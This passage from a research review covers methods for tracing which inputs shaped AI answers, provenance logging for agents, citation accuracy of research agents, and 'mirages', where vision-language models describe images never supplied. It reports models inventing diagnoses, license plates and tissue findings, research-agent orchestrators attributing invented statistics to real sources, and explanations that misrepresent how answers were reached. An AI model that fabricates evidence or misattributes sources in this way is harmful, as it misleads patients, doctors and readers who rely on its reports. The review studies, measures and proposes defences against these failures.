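| Model | Answer | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 13% | 37% | 39% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 3% | 31% | 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 11% | 16% | 17% |
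| mPLUG-Owl3 | 15% | 17% | 17% |

Text was the main influence on all four models' answers, but the image influenced their explanations more than it influenced their answers. An explanation that draws more on the image than the answer did may mislead readers about how the model reached the answer, which is a reason to compare such measurements with models' explanations of their own answers. The gap between answers and explanations was smallest in mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four models and the most accurate on these questions.

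The text share includes the question and the instructions, which any model needs in order to answer, so a share of 85% does not mean that the model could answer 85% of the questions without the picture. Because the calculation uses absolute values, an image patch that makes the answer less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. The shares therefore measure influence but don't show much about whether the image helped. The measurements are also too old to describe current models.

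### Gradients and attention

Removing inputs to test their effect takes many runs, so researchers have looked for faster methods that use the model's internal calculations. A *gradient* measures how quickly the output would change if an input changed slightly. One backward pass through the network, a calculation also used in training, gives the gradient for every input token. *Saliency methods* treat tokens with large gradients as important.

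Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied this to citations. They named their saliency method MIRAGE, but it has no connection with the descriptions of missing images that Asadi and colleagues studied. It works in two steps:

1. For every token of the answer, compare the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the retrieved documents. A large difference marks a token that depends on the documents.
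2. For each of these tokens, find the token the model would have preferred without the documents. Compute the gradient of the difference between the two probabilities with respect to every document token, and cite the documents that contain the tokens with the largest gradients.

If a model answers "Berlin" with the documents but would have answered "Bonn" without them, the second step looks for the words in the documents that favored "Berlin" over "Bonn". On questions in five languages, the resulting citations agreed with human labels 79.0% to 86.7% of the time, depending on the settings. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters agreed with the labels 84.2% of the time when the text was machine-translated into English, and 68.0% of the time when it wasn't. However, the human annotators had judged whether the documents supported the answer, not whether the model had relied on them.

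Gradients are an imperfect substitute for ablation because they describe the effect of a tiny change, while deleting a passage is a large one. If two passages both make an answer nearly certain, a slight change to either has almost no effect. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid this weakness while keeping the speed of gradients. The method attributes outputs to a model's internal components instead of its inputs. It repeatedly keeps a random number of the top-ranked components, replaces the others with values from a different prompt, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original output. After one training step, its scores are on average equivalent to those of a standard gradient method, so the gain comes from further training. It scored 5.6 on a benchmark leaderboard for finding important components, against 1.95 for the runner-up,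 but this result does not show how well it would rank documents or images.

*Attention weights* are another shortcut. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, which control how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The simplest approach averages the weights over all heads and scores passages by how much attention they get. In the ContextCite tests, this came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The average mixes heads that copy facts from the text with others that seem unrelated to the answer.

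Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) introduced AT2 in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. The method learns how much weight to give each attention head. They ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 training examples, about 64,000 passes in total, and fitted the weights to predict the ablations' effects. Once the weights are fitted, scoring the sources of a new answer takes less than half the time of a single pass through the model. AT2 did better than gradients or averaging attention across heads, and about as well as fitting a new linear model with many ablations for every answer. It worked nearly as well when the training examples came from a general dataset rather than the target task.

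*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to models that choose among fixed options without writing text. Its system is trained on leave-one-out scores and uses attention weights to predict how important each sentence or table row is. This adds 2% to 7% to the time of a decision, while leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long and ContextCite with 128 ablations took 68 to 88 times as long. On 3,279 questions, the system agreed with the evidence people had marked more closely than leave-one-out did, although it had learned only from leave-one-out scores. The advantage came partly from documents with duplicate evidence, where deleting one copy gives a weak signal.

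Jevidence also found the evidence for the right answer when the model had chosen a wrong one. This helps a reader check the decision, but a measure of reliance should identify what led the model to the wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues say explicitly that they are looking for information relevant to the question, whether or not it influenced the model. Although their training data measures reliance, their test measures support. Buchmann and Gurevych likewise used attention to find supporting documents. On two datasets not used for training, this gave an average relative improvement of at least 10% over the models' own citations, but it partly failed on questions that required complex reasoning.

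### Comparing cost and accuracy

| Method | Model runs per answer | Access needed | Granularity | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per source, plus one | Output probabilities | Any | Exact for single removals |
| ContextCite | 32 or more | Output probabilities | Usually sentences | Matched or beat leave-one-out, attention and gradients at predicting removals |
| Shapley values, as estimated by Parcalabescu and Frank | About two per input token or image patch | Output probabilities | Tokens and image patches | No known correct values to compare with |
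| Saliency method of Qi and colleagues | Runs with and without documents, plus a backward pass for each document-dependent token | Gradients | Tokens, grouped by document | 79.0% to 86.7% agreement with human labels of support |
| AT2 | Less than one, after about 64,000 for training | Attention weights | Tokens or sentences | About equal to many ablations at predicting removals |
| Jevidence | No extra runs after training | Attention weights | Sentences or table rows | Beat nine other methods at finding human-marked evidence |

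The fast attention methods are less convenient than they appear in the table. Common software for running models quickly does not store attention weights, so a developer has to recompute them or run the model again.

The accuracy results cannot be ranked against each other because the researchers used different standards. One standard is how well a method predicts what happens when an input is removed, which tests reliance but treats the ablation result as the truth. Another is agreement with human-marked evidence, which tests support. Abbas and colleagues instead tested whether a method could identify the claims that came from memory in their test with altered passages.

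The score is the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory above a random claim from the passages, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Leave-one-out scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six small open models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model tested. Removing a passage lowers the probability of every answer that the passage makes plausible, and a model that also has the fact in memory or in another passage can still give the same answer. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to where the claim came from.

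The best signal was the difference between the model's probabilities with and without any passages, measured at the exact token in question. This is similar to the first step of Qi and colleagues' method. The signal averaged 0.79. Measuring the difference over the whole sentence lowered the average to about 0.7, because most words in a sentence carry no information about the disputed fact. A real system would not know in advance which token to examine. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in the answer instead, the result for one model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

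Even the best signal mostly detects whether the model can state a fact without any passages. One model could do this for 220 of the tested facts, yet when given an altered passage, it followed the passage in 191 of those cases. On these 220 facts, the signal scored only 0.65. If a system used the signal to flag claims from memory, more than half of the flags would be wrong at any setting.

When an assistant receives only an X-ray, a note and a blood test, a developer can test every combination in eight runs, so computation isn't a problem. The developer can show the doctor that the diagnosis stays the same without the X-ray, and what the model would conclude from the X-ray alone. If the note and the X-ray each lead to "pneumonia" on their own, the eight runs still won't show which one the assistant used, but the doctor will know that the diagnosis does not depend on the note alone.

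## Recording evidence in agents that search, call tools and keep notes

Eight runs are enough to test every combination of an X-ray, a note and a blood test, but a research agent may read hundreds of web pages before it answers. An *agent* is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web, running a program or saving a note, and receives the result, until it finishes the task. By the time it answers, much of what it read remains only as notes in its own words. Developers therefore try to record the *provenance* of information while the agent works, meaning where each piece came from and what happened to it before the agent answered or acted.

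### One claim's route through an agent

Suppose a hospital manager asks a research agent about a new pneumonia vaccine. The agent finds a web page about a trial, and a claim from that page passes through five steps.

| Step | Wording after the step | What a log can record | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search agent fetches the page | "In adults over 65, the vaccine cut pneumonia admissions by 30% in the first year" | The address, the time and the extracted text | Anything the software failed to extract, such as a table |
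| It summarizes the page | "The vaccine cut pneumonia admissions by 30% in adults over 65" | The prompt and the summary | The time limit |
| It saves a note in memory | "New vaccine cuts pneumonia admissions by 30%" | The note and when the agent saved it | The age group and, in many systems, the link to the page |
| A second agent receives the note | Unchanged | The message, its sender and its recipient | Access to the original page, unless the agent fetches it again |
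| The second agent writes the report | "The vaccine would prevent nearly a third of our pneumonia admissions" | The prompt, the report and its citations | Which of the notes in the prompt, if any, shaped the sentence |

Each change is small, but the final sentence applies a result for adults over 65 to every patient. A complete log contains every version, so an investigator could find the step where the age group was dropped. The investigator would need links between the versions, because a search for matching words would not connect "nearly a third" with "30%".

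*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence in agents, recommends attaching such links when the agent saves a note. Each note should include its source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, a history of changes, and whether it is a direct observation or an inference. Without these details, a later check can examine only the note's wording.

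### Provenance graphs

A *provenance graph* represents these links as a network. In the survey's version, a node is either something with content, such as a page, a tool result, a note or a claim, or an event, such as a search, a tool call or an action. Labeled arrows connect the nodes. The vaccine claim gives this small graph:

- The fetch *generated* the page.
- The summarizing step *used* the page and *generated* the summary, which *derives from* the page.
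- The saving step *used* the summary and *generated* the note, which *derives from* the summary.
- The writing step *used* the note and nine others, and *generated* the claim, which *derives from* the note.
- The claim *triggered* an action, such as an order for vaccine doses.

The "derives from" arrows lead back from the claim to the note, the summary and then the page. They show where the claim came from, but not whether the page supports it. Here, the page supports the summary but not the claim about all patients. Under the survey's definitions, a claim derives from every earlier source in its chain, but those sources don't necessarily support it.

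Wang and colleagues define nine relations, which fall into four groups according to how an investigator can establish them.

| Question | Relations | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does one text back another, conflict with it or make it unusable? | Support, contradict, invalidate | A person or a model reads both and judges |
| Did the agent produce one text by transforming another? | Derive | Compare the texts, or accept the agent's own account |
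| Would a step have happened, or gone differently, without this item? | Trigger, depend on | Usually, change or remove the item and run the step again |
| What did the software pass in, produce or replace? | Use, generate, update | Usually, read the log |

### What a log proves

A log can prove that the software fetched the trial page at a certain time and placed its text in the prompt, but not that the page shaped the claim. The writing step had all ten notes in its prompt, but it may have depended on only one of them, or on none if the model already had the fact as parametric knowledge.

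Wang and colleagues therefore want every arrow labelled by how it was obtained. The running software records some arrows directly, a person or model infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest. A citation is a declared arrow, which they consider the weakest kind. They treat an agent's written reasoning the same way because it is also model output.

Keeping the relations separate makes some failures easier to describe. If a false note leads an agent to order the wrong number of doses, the note triggered the order but did not justify it. A graph with only one kind of arrow, labeled "influenced", would not show the difference.

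More detailed logging doesn't solve this problem, because even a log of every token doesn't record what would have happened without a particular note. For an agent that auditors will later examine, Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on software that can replay a step with an item changed and on people who judge, under fixed rules, whether evidence supports a claim. Replay is ablation applied to an agent, and it takes one run for each suspected link. A fair replay also needs saved copies of the pages and tool results, since the live web may have changed.

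Whoever operates an agent could also edit its log. The survey found no reported tamper protection in the agent observability and provenance systems it compared. Such protection would show that nobody had changed the record, but an inferred arrow in it could still be wrong.

### Why claims are hard to trace through paraphrase and memory

The survey covers 71 works and sorts them along six dimensions: where the records come from, which items and events they contain, how these relate, how detailed the records are and when the system makes them, what form they take, and what purpose they serve. It shows that the field is fragmented. Citation tools link claims to documents but take the documents as given, even when an agent produced them through a tool call. Security tools track untrusted data into tool calls but often don't check whether a claim has support. Memory systems record what an agent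 saves and retrieves, but none of those reviewed fully handles conflicting notes or checks notes against their evidence.

None of the 25 entries in the survey's benchmark catalog tests the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to the final answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a separate survey, also found no benchmark that checks a claim, its citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability together. Wang and colleagues built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed a suitable benchmark. No second person independently checked their coding.

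Paraphrased evidence is hard to trace because an agent can merge several pages into one note or draw a conclusion that none of them states. A page can also change the agent's plan even if none of its words appear in the report. Security researchers have built tools that follow influence through rewording, but Wang and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for long tasks. The most effective tracking tools cover only a single run, so they can show how an agent used a saved note but not how the note was created in an earlier session.

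It is also unclear which graph should count as correct. If two notes both contain the 30% figure, annotators may reasonably disagree about whether the claim depends on one, both or either. One proposal is to accept any graph that fits the record. Another is to score each arrow separately and give less weight to arrows that annotators disagree on. A third is to use the smallest graph that explains the output, but this would discard one of the two notes even though either would have been enough. The same redundancy makes leave-one-out scores misleading.

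### Linking commands to what the computer did

Agents also run commands that change files or contact other computers. An agent's log records which commands it requested, but this doesn't prove that they ran. Operating system records can show that a program ran, but not which agent asked for it. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes software that keeps both kinds of record and combines them in one graph.

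At the agent level, ExecWeave records whatever the agent's software makes available, such as prompts, model requests, tool calls, results and tasks passed to other agents. At the operating-system level, it records processes (running programs), file changes and network connections. An optional component then tries to match each command with a process:

1. It reads the command from the agent's record and identifies the program.
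2. It looks for processes that started after the command, within three seconds by default. The search ends earlier if the tool reports a result or the agent issues another command.
3. It keeps the processes whose program name or command-line arguments match.
4. If exactly one process remains, it adds a link and marks it as inferred and not proof of cause. If none or several remain, it adds no link.

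Suppose two agents each start a Python program within the same second, and one of the programs deletes a file. If we pick the process closest in time, we could blame the wrong agent. Wong and Chen think a false accusation could do more damage than admitting a gap in the record. In controlled tests, ExecWeave added no link when several processes matched, while a rule that always chose the process closest in time created false links.

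The rule can still fail when only one candidate is visible. If ExecWeave misses the right process but detects a similar one, it links the command to the wrong process. Wong and Chen produced this error deliberately. They also found that a simpler rule, which required a single matching program path, did as well as the full method, so their tests show no advantage for the more elaborate matching.

The version of ExecWeave for ordinary computers checks for activity only at intervals, so it can miss short processes. If a process is missing from the graph, that is weak evidence that it didn't run. In tests, ExecWeave detected processes lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 when it checked every 500 milliseconds. At the 500-millisecond interval, it detected processes lasting about 263 milliseconds in 13 of 30 runs.

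Recording also slowed the work. The median increase in running time was 408.8% for a very short task (from about 0.09 to 0.47 seconds), 85.2% for a medium one and 62.3% for a long one (from about 4.1 to 6.7 seconds). These tasks created many files and processes, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model might slow down less.

ExecWeave grades its findings by the evidence behind them. The best grade requires a direct record of a program's request to the operating system, which a more detailed Linux recorder can provide. Any finding that relies on an inferred link gets the lowest grade for classified evidence. Even the best grade covers only what happened on the computer. For example, a record that a program opened a file doesn't show which parts the program read, or whether they affected the agent's answer.

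Wong and Chen also tested the whole system once with a real agent framework, AutoGen, and a small local model. The run produced a graph with 60 nodes and 61 arrows, including three links between agents and the process they ran in. This shows the parts can work together, but no one has yet measured whether the graphs help people find errors.

### How accurate are research agents' citations?

Research agents, which companies often call "deep research" systems, search the web and write long reports with citations. Most evaluations check whether the cited pages support the report. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a language model extracts each cited statement with its web address, removes duplicates and judges whether the page supports the statement. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of supported statements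 in this test ranges from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. These percentages cover only statements with citations. *ReportBench* (2025) separately checks uncited statements against the web.

Later tests produced lower scores. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions from two benchmarks. They used a program to extract the citations, fetched each page and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For each of the 11 closed models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The share of pages that supported the facts was lower, ranging from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Every link from GPT-5.4 worked, but only 48% of its pages supported the facts.

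Checking links therefore misses most of the errors, though the scoring may have caused some of the failures. When a citation followed several uncited sentences, the program applied it to all of them, although the model may have meant it only for the last. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. The paper lists 130 questions, but each model may have answered fewer, because the rates at which models produced a usable report are all multiples of one in thirty. All these models are older than the leading systems of late 2026.

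Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of searches and other tool calls that two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. They attribute the decline to the models confusing facts when they combine too many sources, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

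In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined the agents inside the three open-source systems that ranked highest on a public leaderboard in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, some agents condense web pages, others write notes from the results, and an *orchestrator* assembles the report. In reports on 20 research tasks, the cited pages supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

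To find where an error began, the method works backward from the report:

1. Take a sentence that its citations don't support, and find the text that the orchestrator received which supports it. If that text doesn't fully support the sentence, the orchestrator invented at least part of it.
2. If only uncited text supports the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input.
3. If cited text supports it, check whether the orchestrator copied the necessary citations. It may have left out some or all of them.
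4. If the orchestrator made no error, repeat the test on the agent that wrote the supporting text, until an error or an original web page appears.

A language model makes these judgments. On 50 sentences, its verdicts matched the final human labels 76% of the time.

The researchers also checked a sample of each agent's sentences against that agent's inputs. The following table shows how often they found a mistake, including a missing citation. It leaves out AI-Q's planning agent.

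| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract passages from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarize one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarize all pages from a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Write chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assemble the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made the fewest mistakes, which fits the idea that combining sources causes errors. But the agents also used different models, which may also explain the difference. TrajectoryKit used the same small model throughout, and its orchestrator often attributed invented statistics to real sources.

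Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, although it made mistakes less often than the agents that wrote its notes. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations, and the rest involved invented content. The method probably overstates the orchestrator's share, because it checks the last agent first and stops at the first error it finds. If an earlier agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

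Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to help. One replaced the research notes with passages from the pages they cited, and the other told the orchestrator "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." On 50 questions, each change raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70%. The uncertainty on each figure was 3 to 4 points, so the true gain could be smaller. Citation accuracy rose from 88% to 94% with the original passages and to 91% with the instruction.

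None of these percentages measures reliance, because the orchestrator could have written a supported sentence from parametric knowledge. Hirsch and colleagues used the log to discard citations to pages the system had never retrieved.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it once it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

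This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It starts on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, which would generally include an assistant that diagnoses pneumonia. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

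Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. Organizations that use the systems have a similar duty under Article 26(6), according to the guide *Record keeping*.

The EU AI Act's logging rules are most specific for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for these systems must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 has no such list and doesn't explicitly require a record of which inputs shaped an output. A hospital's log could therefore show that an assistant received an X-ray without showing whether the X-ray affected the diagnosis.

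## Answers about images that were never supplied

Asadi and colleagues call an answer that describes a missing image a *mirage*. Later researchers also use the word for answers that treat a blank or unrelated image as the right one without saying so. Asadi and colleagues distinguish a mirage, in which the input is imaginary, from a hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real task, such as an extra object in a photograph or an invented citation in an essay. A mirage can still contain the correct answer, as when a model with no X-ray guesses "pneumonia" and the patient has it.

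### The Phantom-0 test

Asadi and colleagues wrote a set of 200 questions about images, called Phantom-0, with ten questions in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, license plates, paintings and satellite views. They sent each question to the models without an image and without mentioning that one was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The *mirage rate* is the share of answers that did neither. It averaged over 60% for models that included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI also tests its own models on missing images, but Asadi and colleagues compared models from three companies.

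Many of the answers were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro said that a nonexistent license plate was from Texas and had the number BYR 3342. When the researchers asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with textbook features.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any images, 200 times for each kind. The model often reported a normal result or refused to answer, but it more often named a disease. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, so a failed upload could lead to an unnecessary emergency referral.

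Mirage rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt included a common benchmark instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. The companies' chat apps detected missing images more often than the same models did when programs called them directly, but adding this line removed the difference.

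Chat apps can also handle one kind of missing image well and another badly. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, told ChatGPT and Gemini to restore a photo and not ask any questions. ChatGPT said so when no image was attached, but it turned a blank white image into a strange new scene. Gemini returned the blank image unchanged, but it invented pictures when nothing was attached.

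### Differences between newer models

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vohra told the models that one image was attached, although none was, and asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a picture of a skin mole. Most prompts also included the patient's age, sex and race. The models filled in a form and could leave the diagnosis field empty.

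Sapio (2026) reports in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* that the models invented a diagnosis 18% of the time over 11,700 requests. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of image type and patient description, and Claude for six of them. Gemini did so at most about 6% of the time under any prompt. The 18% is not comparable with the 60% from Phantom-0 because the prompts and the form differed.

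Claude's results also depended on a single word. When the prompt described a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 answers. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. The same change made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. A test that used only one of these wordings could therefore have given Claude a mirage rate of either 94% or zero.

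In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude acknowledged in the explanation that the image was missing but still named melanoma in the diagnosis field. A hospital program that reads only the diagnosis field would miss the warning, and an auditor who reads only the explanation would count the answer as a refusal. Melanoma is more common in older white men, so Claude's guess may have reflected accurate statistics, learned bias or both, and Vohra's experiment can't distinguish between them.

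### High benchmark scores without images

Mirages can also make models look better at reading images than they are. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

Lucky guessing explains only part of the accuracy that models keep without images. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, had only yes-or-no questions in this test, so a model that scores 80% with images could guess randomly without them and still expect to score 50%, or 62.5% of its original accuracy. But on MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images, more than twice the 20% expected from random guessing.

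Lucky guesses are less likely on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave five models 4,751 questions without the images. At least one model was right on 61% of the multiple-choice questions and 17.5% of the open-ended ones. Five random guessers would have reached about 70% on the multiple-choice questions, but the models sometimes declined or returned nothing.

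Questions can also contain patterns that give away the answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model can therefore do very well on this benchmark without being able to read X-rays.

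To find questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark designers often tell it that the image is missing and ask it to guess. This method probably misses some of those questions. When Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 this instruction, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they asked the same questions without mentioning the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 and better in five. They suggest that a model told to guess becomes more cautious and stops using some of the clues in the text, but they did not examine the model's internals to test this.

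They propose instead to remove every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This left only 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter also removes questions answered correctly by luck, so a disproportionate number of the remaining questions have text that points to a wrong answer. The researchers therefore recommend using the filtered sets only to compare the models used for the filtering.

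The AI critic Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took the study as a sign of how far these systems are from general intelligence. Asadi and colleagues claim only that benchmark scores often can't show whether a model used the images, not that models never use them.

### Why models answer without an image

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to how developers train vision-language models. In training, a model receives an image V, a question Q and the correct answer A. The training program adjusts the model to reduce its *loss*, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.

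A model that ignores the image can still learn which answers usually follow which questions. The best such model has a higher average loss than the best model that uses both inputs. The difference is exactly the information that the image adds once the question is known:

extra loss = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given the question alone, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains after the image is added.

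Suppose the question alone makes "yes" 90% likely, and the image settles the answer. A model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of zero. A model that ignores it does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9, and its average loss is:

−0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

Ignoring the image therefore adds 0.47 bits of loss per question. The increase would be 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally likely, and only 0.08 bits if the question made "yes" 99% likely.

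A model with the lowest possible loss would use the image to avoid even a 0.08-bit penalty, so Ahmed and colleagues need a further assumption about how training proceeds. Developers usually build vision-language models on language models that have already learned a great deal from text. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the language part quickly learns to exploit clues in the question, which leaves little error for the image part to learn from.

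The other half of their explanation concerns what the training data leave out. Ordinary training examples always include the right image, so training never corrects the model's response to a missing or wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany the question:

P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

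The sum runs over all possible images. Medical images often enter public collections because they show something unusual. If most training images that accompany questions about moles show melanoma, a model that follows this formula will tend to answer "melanoma". This fits the excess of diseases in Gemini's invented diagnoses, but the formula is an assumption about the model's behavior, and the researchers did not measure it inside the model.

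A model could read every image it receives perfectly and still invent one when an upload fails, because nobody trained it to decline to answer. An invented image, or mirage, is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the images it does receive.

### Checking whether the image fits the question

One remedy is to check the image before the model's answer reaches the user. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, do this with CLIP, a separate network trained to give matching images and captions similar lists of numbers. Their method, TC-LIA, works as follows:

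1. Simple pixel statistics catch images that are blank or contain only noise.
2. CLIP converts the question into a list of numbers and divides the image into patches. At each layer of CLIP's image encoder, the method compares every patch with the question and averages the ten closest matches.
3. The method combines four numbers into a score. The overall similarity of image and question counts for 50%, the average patch match in the later layers for 25%, the increase from the early to the later layers for 15%, and the general upward trend for 10%.
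4. If the score is too low, the system refuses to answer.

The reasoning is that image patches relevant to the question should match it increasingly closely in the later layers, while patches from an unrelated image should not.

The researchers tested TC-LIA with 14 models on 19,004 pairs of questions and images. Each question appeared with the right image, a different image from the same field, an image from another field, and a black image. Without a detector, mirage rates ranged from 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.0% for several older models. With TC-LIA, the rate was 7.5%, and it correctly classified 83.5% of the pairs as related, unrelated or blank.

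Miah and colleagues count mirages as a share of all pairs, including the quarter with the right image, so 75% is the highest possible rate. Among the invalid pairs alone, the rates were 76% to 100% without a detector and 10% with TC-LIA.

A larger system also uses the model's own judgment of whether the image fits. It reached mirage rates of 5.9% to 7.2% and sorted 84.5% to 88.4% of the pairs correctly. This judgment is of little use on its own unless the model is strong. When the researchers just asked the models whether the image fit, Claude Opus 4.8's mirage rate fell to 11.5%, but BLIP2, a small model from 2023, accepted every image.

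The image checks add only about 6.5% to the running time, but they have a serious weakness in medicine. On chest X-rays from ReXVQA, TC-LIA scored the right X-ray above another one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. The comparison across layers may also be unnecessary. Using a single overall similarity score and the same filter for blank images, SigLIP, a newer network of the same kind as CLIP, ranked a valid pair above an invalid one 90.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for TC-LIA.

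### Looking for mirages in the model's activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for mirage behavior while the right image was present.

They first collected examples of answers that did and did not depend on the image by running each question with and without its image. If the two runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labeled the answer with the image as mirage-like. If the run without the image returned a statement that the model couldn't answer, they labeled the answer with the image as non-mirage. They also reworded each question four times and looked for pairs in which one wording produced a mirage-like answer and another did not. Both answers in a pair concern the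 same image and nearly the same question, so a probe can't distinguish them just by recognizing the topic.

On these pairs, simple linear probes were right up to 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B, a small open model, and up to 81% for the larger Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier that saw only the text of the answers was right 45% to 67% of the time, so the activations seem to contain more information than the wording. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image were right up to 97% of the time.

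The 97% is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers assigned the labels by comparing runs with and without the image, and this probe compares the same two runs. The labels can also be wrong when other evidence makes the image redundant, because a model that read the image correctly may give the same answer without it.

Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, add that Ben-Levi and colleagues never checked whether the answers given with the image were correct. Hao and Floresca started with cases that MedGemma, a medical model, answered correctly and confidently from a clear image. They then added blur or noise in 14 steps, ending with a black image. At some point, MedGemma gave confident correct answers no more often than a program would be correct by always choosing the most frequent answer. Even then, the model answered instead of abstaining in 16% to 100%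 of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage.

Probes at this point could predict from the activations whether MedGemma would answer or abstain. Given a random case of each, they ranked the one it answered higher 89.5% to 99.4% of the time. These predictions do not show whether the model should answer. Hao and Floresca caution that their threshold does not prove that the useful evidence in an image is gone.

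Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. If so, removing clues from benchmark questions would prevent only the text-based kind. The main evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few clues. They present the idea as a hypothesis because they did not change any activations to see whether the mirages stopped.

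### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues try to remove the cause with a training method called TIDE, which has two stages:

1. The model learns to match each question with its correct image among five candidates. This stage changes only the *projector*, the part that converts the output of the image encoder into a form the language model can use.
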